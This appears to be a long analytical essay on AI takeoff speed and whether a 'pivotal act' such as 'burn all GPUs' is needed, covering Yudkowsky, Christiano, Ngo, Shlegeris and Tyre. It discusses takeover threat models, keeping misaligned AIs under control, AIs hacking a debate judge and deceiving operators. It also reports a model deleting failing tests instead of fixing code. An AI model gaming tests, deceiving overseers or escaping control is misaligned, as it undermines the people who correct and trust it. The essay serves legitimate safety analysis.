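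So a gradual takeoff does not by itself rule out a project able to act alone. Kokotajlo concluded that there is a strong automatic tendency against dominance to the extent that a takeoff is spread over many projects. But he thought a lead of a few months to a few years would be enough for a project to dominate if it could keep that lead, and he guessed that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably achieve this. Christiano disagreed with him about companies but, as Kokotajlo noted with some surprise, agreed about major nations. Christiano thought it quite possible for a great power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated.

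### What if AI takes over the research?

A takeoff can start gradually, with many companies sharing ideas and selling products, and then become much faster and more private. *Soft-hard takeoff* suggests that Christiano and MIRI may have disagreed mainly about the period before the takeoff proper, and much less about its speed once it began. If so, a strategist could accept everything Christiano said about the gradual part and still worry about the faster part that follows.

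The most likely cause of such a change is AI that can do AI research. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes explosions by how much of the industry takes part. In a software intelligence explosion, AI writes better AI software, which then writes still better software, all on existing computers. An AI-technology explosion also includes the design of better chips, and a full-stack explosion includes the factories that make them. The paper concludes that a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one country or company, while a full-stack explosion would spread it over many countries and industries.

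Software can improve inside one company's data centres without anyone else seeing it, so the leader gets almost all of the resulting acceleration in AI progress. A chip factory depends on suppliers in many countries and sells to several customers, so its improvements help rivals too.

Whether the software loop speeds up or dies down depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Let r be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. More efficient software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers. If r is greater than 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the greater difficulty of finding ideas, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer and the loop dies down.

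For illustration, let r be 2 and let the first doubling take 12 months. The following ones take about 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and so on. On paper, software becomes infinitely good after 41 months. In reality it would reach some physical limit a little earlier, but the formula is good enough to show what happens on the way. Suppose that a rival follows exactly the same path three months later, and that neither project learns anything from the other:

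| Time left until the formula breaks down | Leader's advantage in software |
|---|---|
| 41 months | 1.15 times |
| 12 months | 1.6 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |

The two projects look like close competitors for more than three years, and nearly all of the leader's advantage appears in the last few months. Someone who looked at the market after two years would conclude that the capacity argument was obviously right, but could still be wrong about those last months.

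But the same model implies that the advantage is temporary. When the leader reaches the limit of what software can do on its hardware, it stops pulling away, and the rival reaches the same limit three months later. The leader has only a brief period of great superiority in which to make that superiority permanent or unnecessary. If doing so requires new factories, or even the cooperation of a few slow institutions, three months may be too short.

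The numbers in such models are mostly guesses. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes a simulation that draws its parameters at random from a range of plausible values. To estimate one of them, how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, the researcher interviewed people about how AI might become more efficient than the human brain and how large the gains could be. The researcher later agreed with critics that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The estimate of r matters just as much, because the illustration above would show no acceleration if r were 1.

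AI research may also be limited by computing power, because it requires experiments. If a company had a million brilliant AI researchers but a fixed number of chips, most of the researchers might be waiting to run experiments. The AIs could then improve AI software quickly only if they learned more from each experiment.

### Is AI getting better at research?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability directly by giving AI models eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI, the same one every time, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem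 was the baseline.

The main measure is a compute multiplier. If a model needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that the expert reached in 40, its multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

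These results make a software explosion more plausible. Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI research will speed up. The probability that improving research judgement alone would keep the acceleration going rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that judgement improves as fast in real laboratories as on their eight problems.

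A second measure from the same experiment compares only the quality of a model's final result with the expert's, ignoring how much computing the model used. This measure has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The value of a lead depends greatly on which measure is used. A project three months ahead has twice its rival's research efficiency if the doubling time is three months, but its results are only about 15% better if the doubling time is 14.6 months.

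Efficiency matters for the feedback loop because it determines how fast a company can move with the chips it has. But an act that nobody else can match or resist probably needs results that nobody else can get, and progress on that measure has been steady. The models also have not produced the kind of breakthrough on which Yudkowsky's argument depends. The researchers used an AI to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Many adjusted or combined known methods, and a few changed a known method substantially. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions.

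The problems were also easier to make progress on than most real research, because the models could check their score after each experiment. When the researchers removed these scores on four of the problems, two models' multipliers fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The test also did not include choosing which problem to work on, which may be the most important part of a researcher's judgement.

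### How large are the leads now?

Successive leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic lie close to the same trend in TasteVal. If one company had pulled far ahead in research ability, its models should score well above the other's. The shared trend is only weak evidence that the companies are moving together, because the uncertainty about each model is large. For example, two Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, had multipliers of 2.25 and 1.68 on the seven problems that both attempted. That difference amounts to a little over a month of progress at the recent rate, and the test is not precise enough to be confident about it.

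A rival may also be able to close a gap of a month or two by spending more. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments. It became about 1.4 times as efficient, equivalent to 1.4 months of progress, and each attempt cost 53% more. This estimate is a best guess, because the confidence interval includes no improvement. If it holds up, a rich company that is slightly behind can catch up this way, at least until the leader does the same.

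Tests like this one compare only models that companies have released, and date each model from its release. They would therefore miss a private lead that a project was building with unreleased systems, as in Kokotajlo's scenario of companies going quiet. Close competition between public models shows that nobody has yet turned a private lead into an overwhelming public one, but it is much weaker evidence about what will happen once the leading systems do most of their work inside the companies that built them.

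The capacity argument is therefore strong as long as progress stays shared. Faster progress doesn't help a company act alone if its lead shrinks at the same rate, and neither does crossing a sudden threshold if its rivals cross it a few weeks later. The argument is much weaker if one company can automate its research, keep the results to itself and complete a pivotal act in the few months before its rivals catch up. Nobody has shown that a company could do all three, but a gradual start doesn't rule it out.

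The kind of careful project that MIRI had in mind also has to use some of its lead for safety work. If it has a three-month lead and capability doubles every month, one month of extra safety work cuts its advantage from eight times to four times, and three months leave it with none. Doing the work earlier, while progress is still slow, reduces its advantage just as much, because the project is still a month behind where it would have been when the doublings speed up. A reckless project that skips the work keeps its whole lead. MIRI expected a delay of several years for most designs, which is longer than almost any lead discussed here. So even if a gradual takeoff leaves some project able to dominate the others, that project is less likely to be one that anybody would want to perform a pivotal act.

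## Why did Yudkowsky say in 2022 that a pivotal act is still needed?

By 2022 many alignment researchers expected a gradual takeoff and had stopped planning around a single project far ahead of its rivals. Yudkowsky didn't expect a careful project with a long lead either, but he argued in his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that humanity would die unless some project performed a pivotal act.

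### The argument step by step

Most of points 4 to 11 belong to one argument, which has six steps:

1. Within two years of the leading developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too.
2. If the powerful developers all hold back, they only delay this, because better chips and algorithms let weaker and weaker groups build AGI.
3. A developer that builds a weak, safe system does nothing to stop the others.
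4. So while only one or a few developers have AGI, one of them must use it for a single very large task that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one.
5. An AI that can do anything so large can also kill everyone, so its safety has to come from its design and not from its weakness.
6. Nobody can teach an AI to do this through cheap, harmless practice, so its alignment has to carry over from safe training to a dangerous task and work the first time.

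Nine months earlier, Yudkowsky had discussed the timing with Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher, in the first of several online conversations that MIRI published. Yudkowsky said that in the best case there would be three months to two years in which very few developers had AGI and could all choose not to make it powerful enough to destroy the world. He expected less than five years to pass between AGI of roughly human ability and AGI that would end the world if someone gave it more computing power.

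In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky considered how long governments could hold AGI back. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 44 in seven years. At that rate, if dangerous AGI needed 10,000 chips at first, it would need about 227 after seven years and about five after fourteen. A government would find it much harder to keep track of five chips in a garage than 10,000 in one building.

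Yudkowsky accepted that the great powers could keep AGI locked up for the first seven years if they controlled all the chips used to train AI. But he was assuming an AGI that resembled nuclear weapons, with clear danger thresholds and no temptation to push past them. He also worried that somebody would invent a new approach to AI, after which governments would have to police individual chips. He therefore thinks restraint gives the world more time, possibly a lot, but that this time will run out unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere.

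Yudkowsky gave Facebook's AI laboratory as an example of a developer that a safe, weak system wouldn't stop. He wrote that its leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety. If a careful company used its AI only for harmless jobs, he argued, Facebook could still destroy the world six months later.

Yudkowsky compared an AI performing a pivotal act to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while its design keeps working. Such an act is also hard to practice. A developer can let an AI lose a board game a million times, but people would notice if it failed a thousand times to disable the world's AI hardware.

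The conclusion that one developer must act also assumes that no government or other institution will stop the others, and *AGI Ruin* offers little support for this. Yudkowsky says only that the chips are everywhere, researchers keep publishing better algorithms, and some large companies don't take the danger seriously. All of that was true in 2022, but it describes the world before anyone had seen a frightening AI.

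### What "burn all GPUs" meant

Yudkowsky's usual example of a large enough act is "burn all GPUs" (the chips that do most of the computing for AI). In the 2021 conversation with Ngo, he phrased it as "melt all GPUs" and explained why he used it.

Yudkowsky used the example of an AI that hunts down every GPU to convey roughly how powerful an AI a pivotal act would need, and how far any such act would lie outside the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable ideas. He didn't recommend this act, because the AI would have to operate safely all over the world, in surroundings its makers could never fully predict, and he thought this would be needlessly hard to align. He told Ngo that he had an easier act in mind, also outside the Overton window, but he didn't say what it was.

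In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls his example of a pivotal act, burning all GPUs, a mild overestimate of the power required. It has to be an overestimate for him to honestly tell shocked listeners that he isn't advocating it. If no less demanding act would save the world, burning all GPUs would be the correct thing to do.

Yudkowsky gave another reason in a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a post in which the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed that many institutions should share the work of making the world safe. Yudkowsky wrote that he had used the term pivotal act "to be frank about these things being scary". A plan to monitor the world's computers sounds gentler only if it leaves out what will happen to countries that refuse. He added that nobody can tell whether a proposal is less scary until its author makes it more specific. This is a good rule, but it also applies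 to the easier act that he declined to describe to Ngo.

Yudkowsky also used the example to test alignment research. When someone proposed a way to make AI safe, he asked how they could use it to align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He found that many clever proposals failed this test, because either the resulting system wasn't powerful enough to do this, or it was and the proposal no longer made it safe.

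A commenter on *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment plans* applied the same test to debate, a scheme in which AIs argue against each other in front of a judge. If the AIs plan ahead to win, they will probably think of breaking out and hacking the judge. The commenter doubted that AIs that don't plan ahead like this could do anything pivotal.

The test is useful for exposing alignment schemes that work only on weak systems. But it assumes that the world needs an AI powerful enough to burn all GPUs. If people can end the acute risk period in some other way, a method that reliably aligns moderately capable AI is worth having even if it fails the test.

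Destroying the chips may not be enough either. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a post written after the release of GPT-5, asks what would stop people from building new ones, and argues that the example focuses too much on hardware and too little on people and power structures. Wei Dai also worried about replacements. In a separate exchange, Yudkowsky answered that the act counts only if it also prevents anyone from assembling new networks of GPUs, so that AGI development stays suspended indefinitely. That is a reasonable answer, but it requires somebody to enforce the suspension permanently, so the act is no longer a single event.

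After Yudkowsky's first conversation with Ngo, a reader asked what would happen to a team that carried out a pivotal act. Unless a major government backed the team, the reader expected the nearest authorities to arrest everyone and seize the AGI immediately. Yudkowsky replied that a team with so much power could probably make itself hard to arrest by threatening to use that power on other targets. But he admitted that he couldn't see how anyone would realistically get into this position, even if alignment were solved. He didn't expect the owners of any large AI laboratory, or their governments, to knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act. The best he could suggest was that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might form an isolated team or make an emergency pact with Singapore.

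The reader doubted that a small country could withstand the pressure after helping destroy so much of other people's property. Yudkowsky didn't know how to solve this political problem, but he considered it much less hopeless than alignment. The reader pointed out that if nobody worked on the political problem, a miraculous solution to alignment might be wasted.

### Are there really no weak pivotal acts?

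Yudkowsky states flatly that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning pivotal acts that need only an AI too weak to be dangerous. If there were one, the argument of *AGI Ruin* would fail at its fifth step, and the first aligned system could be far less capable than he thinks it must be.

Yudkowsky gives two main reasons for thinking that a weak AI couldn't perform a pivotal act. First, people have looked for such an act and haven't found one. Second, if an act were easy enough for a weak AI, people could presumably perform it now. They can't, because the rival developers they would have to stop are about as capable as they are. The AI would therefore have to work out things that no human can, which makes it too capable to be safe through weakness alone.

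Yudkowsky thinks an ordinary training process that teaches an AI to invent powerful new technology will probably also teach it to outwit people, because the two skills have more in common than they seem to. By analogy, he says nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones, because those skills are nearly the same. He offers this analogy in reply to the objection that an AI might be brilliant at one thing and hopeless at everything else.

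Yudkowsky did allow an exception for the kind of theorem-proving AI mentioned on Arbital, which he told Ngo might become superhuman without becoming dangerous. If aliens had promised an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, he would have considered theorem-proving the obvious line of research. AI has become much better at mathematics since that conversation, but there is still no known theorem whose proof would give humanity an aligned superintelligence.

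How much the failed searches prove depends on how hard people looked. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that people have looked for weak pivotal acts without finding any. But a commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, who wanted to find acts less destructive and easier to align than melting GPUs, wrote that "there just hasn't been very much serious analysis and debate" about the options. Another commenter, who largely shared Yudkowsky's outlook, complained that the whole community had avoided thinking about pivotal acts for years.

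There also seems to be little public record of a search. *Pivotal Acts*, an index of forum posts on the subject, includes an April 2022 post called *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, which is about the kind of system Yudkowsky said he would welcome, but the post received only four comments. People may have searched harder in private, partly because some thought it dangerous to discuss such ideas openly, but outsiders can't give much weight to work they can't see.

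The second reason is stronger, but it overlooks that people can fail to do something today for reasons other than lack of insight. It may take far more labour than they can afford, or they may not want to do it yet. An AI can supply huge amounts of ordinary thinking without being cleverer than its operators in any dangerous way. Yudkowsky saw this possibility. He told Ngo that an AI trained until it could solve hard scientific problems would probably no longer be shallow enough to be safe. His only qualm was that developers could now buy shallow thinking "in larger quantities than this Earth has ever seen".

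Ngo proposed a candidate that fits this gap. AI would help monitor every potential AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint project without each worrying that the other was secretly racing ahead. Checking enormous numbers of records and sensor readings is work that a fairly weak AI could do.

Yudkowsky rejected the idea for two reasons. Countries don't behave like that in history books, and any monitoring they would actually accept wouldn't work well enough once the knowledge of how to build AGI had spread. He added that the AI wasn't doing much of the work, so people could try this immediately if it were possible. (He asked them not to, because he thought it would backfire.)

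The history of dangerous weapons is more mixed than this suggests. Ngo remarked that if someone had described the next 80 years of nuclear weapons to Yudkowsky in the 1930s, he would have called it insanely optimistic. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well. Carl Shulman added that the verification provisions for nuclear and chemical weapons had worked, but that the biological weapons treaty had none because the great powers didn't care much about those weapons. He thought the AI equivalent of that treaty would be a pleasant statement of safety principles that everybody signed and nobody enforced, which Yudkowsky found incredibly plausible.

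Yudkowsky also argued that AGI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Unlike a bomb, he said, AI brings its owner more wealth as it becomes more powerful, until it reaches some unknown level at which it causes a global catastrophe. Nuclear weapons are also easier to restrict because they require uranium, which is scarce. AI algorithms can spread anywhere, and improvements to them keep reducing the number of chips that a project needs.

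Monitoring therefore isn't a weak pivotal act in the strict sense. One project can't perform it with its own AI, because most of the work is getting rival governments to agree. If it only holds for seven years, it also needs something else to make the gain last. But monitoring might still help bring about a pivotal outcome, the safer state of the world that the act is for. Ngo's plan mostly lacks political will, which governments might acquire without anyone building a dangerous AI first.

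Yudkowsky gave similar answers to Ngo's other proposals. One was to use AI to produce arguments, proofs or demonstrations alarming enough to make world leaders restrict AGI. Yudkowsky said that sufficiently compelling arguments amounted to superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst skill to try to align. This seems right about an AI extremely good at persuasion, but it doesn't cover demonstrations. If a weak system visibly deceives its operators, they can show officials what happened without needing an AI to persuade anyone.

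Ngo also suggested using AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this would require an even more dangerous system than an ordinary pivotal act would, since the system would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He thought a team that could trust an AI with this should use it for something less demanding first.

### Which steps need a fast takeoff?

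Several developers could reach AGI within two years of each other at almost any speed of takeoff. If anything, a gradual takeoff makes this more likely, because rivals stay close together. Small groups also become more dangerous as chips and algorithms improve, whether or not the first AGI arrived suddenly. So someone can reject FOOM entirely and still accept the first two steps of the argument.

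The claim that weaker AI systems would not stop anyone from building dangerous AGI depends much more on how fast takeoff is. It is most convincing if the first dangerous AGI appears in a world much like today's, with similar security, laws and opinions about AI. Yudkowsky had told Christiano that he expected something like this. He thought companies would add one superhuman AI skill to an otherwise human business, collect their profits and attempt nothing more ambitious.

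Ngo expected people to do whatever the AIs couldn't, which would make the effects of AI grow more smoothly. If he is right, many weaker systems could together make the world much harder to destroy, even though none of them would perform a pivotal act on its own. Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin* starts from a similar possibility.

Ngo moved some way towards Yudkowsky's view during their conversations. Thinking about what an AI would need to invent a new field of engineering made him more sympathetic to the idea of a sudden jump in ability. But it also made him expect AGI to take longer, which would leave more time to do useful things with narrow AI first.

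Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated, thought they disagreed about two big questions. One was whether AIs would acquire a deep, general ability to solve problems that quickly turned them from harmless to frightening. The other was how easily people could end the acute risk period before that happened, for example with politics or harmless AI alone. In a fast takeoff, there is hardly any time when AI is both useful and harmless, so Yudkowsky is probably right on both questions. A gradual takeoff provides that time, but people still have to use it to end the acute risk period.

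A gradual takeoff also gives developers more systems to practise on, which makes the last step of the argument less frightening but doesn't remove the problem. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI may not have a real opportunity to overpower its makers until it is already fully dangerous, so tests on weaker systems can only imitate that situation.

### Most urgent when least possible

The argument in *AGI Ruin* depends on other developers being close behind the leader, since otherwise stopping them wouldn't be urgent. But close rivals also make the act harder. Suppose a project needs four months to check its system and three more to carry out the act. A two-year lead would leave it 17 months to spare, but with a three-month lead it would still be checking the system when the next developer caught up. Both leads are within the range Yudkowsky gave Ngo, and four months is far less than MIRI expected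 the safety work to take for most designs.

Yudkowsky thinks a longer lead makes a pivotal act more feasible but no less necessary. He expects governments to waste the extra time, so without the act a longer lead would only postpone the moment when somebody destroys the world. People who expect a gradual takeoff tend to think that a two-year lead would also make the act less necessary, because governments could use that time too.

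Scott Alexander suggested a compromise, which other readers quoted when discussing the essay. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act wasn't necessarily a good idea. But he thought that a project should perhaps act if it finds that its AI could disable every competitor, because it has then learned that takeoff is fast and that regulation has failed to stop even its own work. A strategist who considers a fast takeoff unlikely can accept this policy without basing plans on it. The policy does require the project to judge correctly that its own AI is aligned, which Yudkowsky considers the hardest part.

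Yudkowsky doubted that any project would get that far. In 2021 he told Ngo that, barring a miracle, humanity on its current course seemed to be "well over an order of magnitude away from surviving". He insisted that he was judging what people were doing, and that they could still do something else. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that there was no plan, and that he would gladly accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

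He was therefore saying that a pivotal act was necessary but would probably fail. The capacity argument can't refute this, because even if someone proved that no careful project will ever have a long enough lead, Yudkowsky could agree and become more pessimistic. The need argument does contradict him, because it implies that the other developers won't necessarily destroy the world if no project stops them.

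## Does a gradual takeoff make a pivotal act unnecessary?

Christiano argued briefly that a pivotal act is unnecessary in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his June 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*. In the fifth disagreement on his list, he explains that he considers the whole idea misguided. He expects aligned AI systems to shorten the acute risk period through many separate contributions, none of which has to be dramatic.

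### Three ways to reduce the risk

Aligned systems can speed up alignment research. Better methods make it easier to build a safe AGI, so fewer developers have a reason to build a dangerous one. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes an ambitious version in which developers first create AI agents that resemble the most trustworthy and competent people alive, and then direct them to solve whatever remains of the problem. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that an AI able to do alignment research would be too dangerous to trust. This is a strong objection to handing all of the research over to AI, but a much weaker one to using AI for the routine parts.

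Aligned systems can also help people demonstrate the danger. A developer who doubts that AI would deceive its makers may reconsider after seeing it happen in a controlled experiment, and a government may act on the same evidence.

Finally, aligned systems can use up what Christiano calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI would have used to grow. For example, an AI that escaped in 2022 would have found badly protected computers, unnoticed profitable investments and promising research that nobody had started. If millions of aligned AIs have already spent years securing the computers, making the investments and doing the research, the same AI will find far fewer such opportunities.

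None of these has to be decisive alone, because their effects combine. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the acute risk period lasts ten years and that each year carries a 10% chance of catastrophe:

| What changes | Chance of surviving the period |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% |
| Better alignment methods halve the period to five years | 59% |
| Demonstrations cut the yearly risk by a third | 50% |
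| Lost opportunities for unaligned AI cut the yearly risk by a third | 50% |
| All three | 80% |

Someone looking for a pivotal act would reject each of the three as inadequate, even though together they more than double the chance of survival. Christiano complains that the search for single acts leads to unrealistic ideas of what AI labs should do.

The calculation does assume that the period ends. With all three changes, the yearly risk is about 4.4%, and if it stayed there for fifty years, humanity would have only a 10% chance of surviving. Taking away an unaligned AI's opportunities lowers the risk but doesn't end it. Better alignment methods end it only if every developer able to build a dangerous AGI uses them, including those who see no need to.

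### What would companies fix anyway?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had already described in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect* (2022) how a gradual takeoff changes the work of people worried about extinction. In a fast takeoff, he wrote, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the people who already fear it do most of the alignment research. In a gradual takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in ordinary products that can't destroy anything, and the companies selling those products assign large numbers of people to work on them.

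The job of those who fear extinction then becomes predicting which parts of the problem companies will neglect, and working on those. Shlegeris calls this a strange collaboration across time with a much larger group of future researchers, who will be in charge of aligning powerful systems but may not be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead. To choose a research project, people therefore have to guess what others will find obvious, and when.

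Shlegeris had misjudged some of his colleagues' work by overlooking this. For example, Christiano had proposed iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a method in which people use their current AI systems to help train and check the next ones. Shlegeris came to think that developers would obviously do a simple version of this without being told to, and that the same was true of debate between AIs. He summed up his view as "IDA is futurism, not a proposal", which he admitted was a slight exaggeration.

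If he is right, a careful project doesn't have to solve alignment by itself and then impose the result on everyone else. But companies have the strongest reasons to fix faults that customers notice, such as wrong answers, because those faults reduce sales. An AI that behaves well only until it has a chance to seize power may still sell well, so the faults companies are most likely to neglect may be the ones that kill people.

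### Would a few years with human-level AI help?

Shlegeris returned to the subject in the comments on MIRI's *The problem* (2025), an introduction to AI as an extinction threat. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond soon and aggressively. In support, MIRI claimed that AI becomes far better than any human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards.

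One commenter objected that this was false of chess, Go, essays and computer code, among other things. A defender of the essay agreed that the sentence was hyperbolic, estimating that chess programs took about 40 years to get from roughly human ability to serious superiority, and Go programs about eight. The defender suggested saying instead that once machines can compete with professionals at a task, people usually can't keep up for more than a handful of years.

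Shlegeris thought this milder wording made the case for an AI takeover much more complicated. If it was right, AIs about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and computer security might exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones. The importance of AI would be far more obvious during those years. Developers could use the human-level AIs for alignment research, study when serious misalignment appears in them, and give them jobs that nobody would trust a superintelligence to do. Some of these AIs might themselves be misaligned, but he thought developers could probably keep them under control.

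The defender asked whether three years of this would change the conclusion. One reply was that it made a takeover seem about a third as likely. The remaining risk is still substantial, and Shlegeris himself put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%.

Another commenter thought all the stories about how this time might save humanity were wild and would tend to fail together. This is a problem for the need argument and for the illustration above, which treats the three improvements as independent. Alignment research, demonstrations and defensive work all require developers to spend time and computing power on safety. If competition stops them from doing so, all three may fail at once.

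Yudkowsky made a different objection in the comments on *The Problem*. He asked readers to imagine a city raising a dragon that will eventually be strong enough to burn the city down. Whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, its keepers must at some point rely on lessons they learned when it was too small to do much harm. Raising a hundred dragons with a hundred owners doesn't help, because each owner must do the same.

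Shlegeris agreed that nobody can remove all the risk from that leap, but he didn't see why it would probably fail. He distinguished between when AIs begin to want to take over and when they become able to. If they become highly capable long before they want to take over, people can use them to help with alignment. If they want to take over long before they are able to, people can catch weak AIs plotting and test ways to stop it. The worst case is that both happen at nearly the same time, which is more likely when progress is fast, so a gradual takeoff helps even though the leap remains.

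Yudkowsky replied with a hypothetical in which two dozen things change between the stage at which people can survive a failure and the stage at which they can't. Half of the changes give some early sign, and clever researchers anticipate another six. Nobody anticipates the remaining six, and everyone dies if those six cause a third of the researchers' solutions to fail.

*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a fictional dialogue about this exchange, questions the arithmetic because it treats related problems as independent. If 24 independent things must all go right and each has a 95% chance, the chance of overall success is only 29%. To reach 90%, each would need a chance of about 99.6%, which sounds absurdly high. Someone could have used the same method to argue that AI would never draw attractive pictures, since it would have to get hands, birds, colours and composition right.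 AI does draw them, because a system that learns to handle one of these problems often learns to handle the others.

One reader of the dialogue suggested looking at a developer's record. A team that has repeatedly prevented minor problems deserves somewhat more trust than one that fixes each problem only after it appears, because the second team will probably handle the next problem the same way, which won't help if that problem is fatal. A developer's record seems a better guide than a count of possible failures, and a gradual takeoff gives developers time to build one.

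The response to warning signs in 2025 was poor. Yudkowsky pointed out that Anthropic's model Sonnet was deleting tests that its code failed instead of fixing the code, and that no worldwide halt had followed. Shlegeris answered that many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted this kind of cheating for years, so it was a bad example of a surprise. He was right about that, but companies had still released systems with a fault that researchers had predicted.

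A gradual process can also be too quick to learn from. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building in 1929. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and more likely a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to move their own troops. In 1940 the Germans got through too quickly for that. Their battalions crossed the border one after another, but France couldn't study the first and rebuild its defences before the next arrived.

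The useful period before superintelligence might be similarly short. One participant in the exchange about *The Problem* thought it plausible that AI would be very helpful for safety work for at least six months to a year before the real danger began. A laboratory could do a lot of research in that time, but most legislatures would struggle to pass and enforce a law.

### Can many careful developers offset one careless one?

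Even several good years might not be enough if attack is much easier than defence. Steven Byrnes argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that many careful developers might then be unable to make up for a careless one. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes his essay as focusing on ruthless attacks by misaligned AGI in the near term, before society has strengthened its defences.

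Eli Tyre worked out the conditions more fully in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*. He considered a takeoff in which the strongest AI is never far ahead of the next, and asked when the world would still need someone to prevent dangerous systems from being switched on at all. His answer depends on three features of the available weapons:

- **Attack or defence.** If people can defend themselves as easily as others can attack them, building defences makes at least as much sense as striking first.
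- **Intelligence or resources.** Imagine two AIs that each command a fleet of drones, one of them half as clever again as the other. If the less clever AI can win with a few extra drones, humanity's much greater resources offer real protection. If it would need a thousand times as many, they offer very little.
- **Cost and secrecy.** Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, but they are so difficult and expensive to make that only about nine countries have them. Governments have a chance of enforcing a ban on a weapon like that. They have almost none if anyone can make it cheaply and quietly.

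Tyre thinks a pivotal act is necessary if there is a weapon that is cheap or easy to hide and that favours either the attacker or the cleverer side. If there is no such weapon, a large number of fairly well-aligned AIs could defeat attacks by even the most powerful system in the world, as long as it wasn't too far ahead of them and they didn't collude with it.

He expects such a weapon to exist because an attacker can choose where to fight and needs only one weak point, so defenders have to be strong everywhere. The world might happen to favour defence when the first generation of scientifically capable AIs arrives, but the next generation could follow within months and discover new weapons, and the defenders would have to be lucky again.

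A reader objected that this proves too much. Russia could also choose how to attack Ukraine, but failed to conquer it quickly. German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost. Tyre was unsure how to answer, but suggested that aggressors usually want to take over a country, not annihilate it, and that people mostly remember evenly matched conflicts because lopsided ones ended quickly or never began.

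The objection shows that an advantage in one kind of fighting often doesn't decide a war, but it is less reassuring about an AI that doesn't need to occupy anything or keep anyone alive. Tyre's argument is therefore strongest for attacks that could kill nearly everyone at once, and much weaker for attacks that leave defenders able to recover and respond.

A commenter on Tyre's essay suggested a middle course between striking before a hostile AI exists and waiting for it to attack. People might be able to act once they can tell that an AI is hostile but before it has the resources to do much harm. Christiano's point about lost opportunities supports this approach, because an AI that finds few easy gains will take longer to collect those resources. But someone would have to watch for hostile systems continuously and have permission to stop them.

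Defenders might struggle to get permission for the actions needed to stop a hostile AI. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has suggested that good AI will stop bad AI, but *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that obeys its owners must in practice obey the law too, because the owners are liable for what it does. An attacking AI has no such restriction. If the only effective defence involves breaking into somebody else's computers, for example, a law-abiding company may not be allowed to use it.

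Tyre concludes that humanity needs "something like a pivotal act", but he allows for one backed by a state or a coalition of states as well as one carried out by a single laboratory.

### What if every AGI obeys its owner?

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a 2024 forum post, describes a danger that would remain even if every developer could keep control of its AI. The post predicts that the first AGIs will follow their owners' instructions, partly because this is probably easier to achieve than an AI with good values of its own, and partly because the people in charge of AGI projects like power.

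The author doesn't expect the first owner of an AGI to stop others from building their own. In a fairly slow takeoff, the first AGI would have no overwhelming technology, so its owner would have to sabotage rival projects and then monitor the whole world for new ones. The attempt could fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try. AGIs able to improve themselves would then spread until somebody told one to hide, grow stronger and take over.

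The risk grows with the number of owners. If each had, say, a 1% chance per year of giving that order, the chance that at least one of them did so in a given year would be about 5% with five owners and 63% with a hundred. Better alignment methods don't lower these figures, because the AI is doing exactly what its owner wants.

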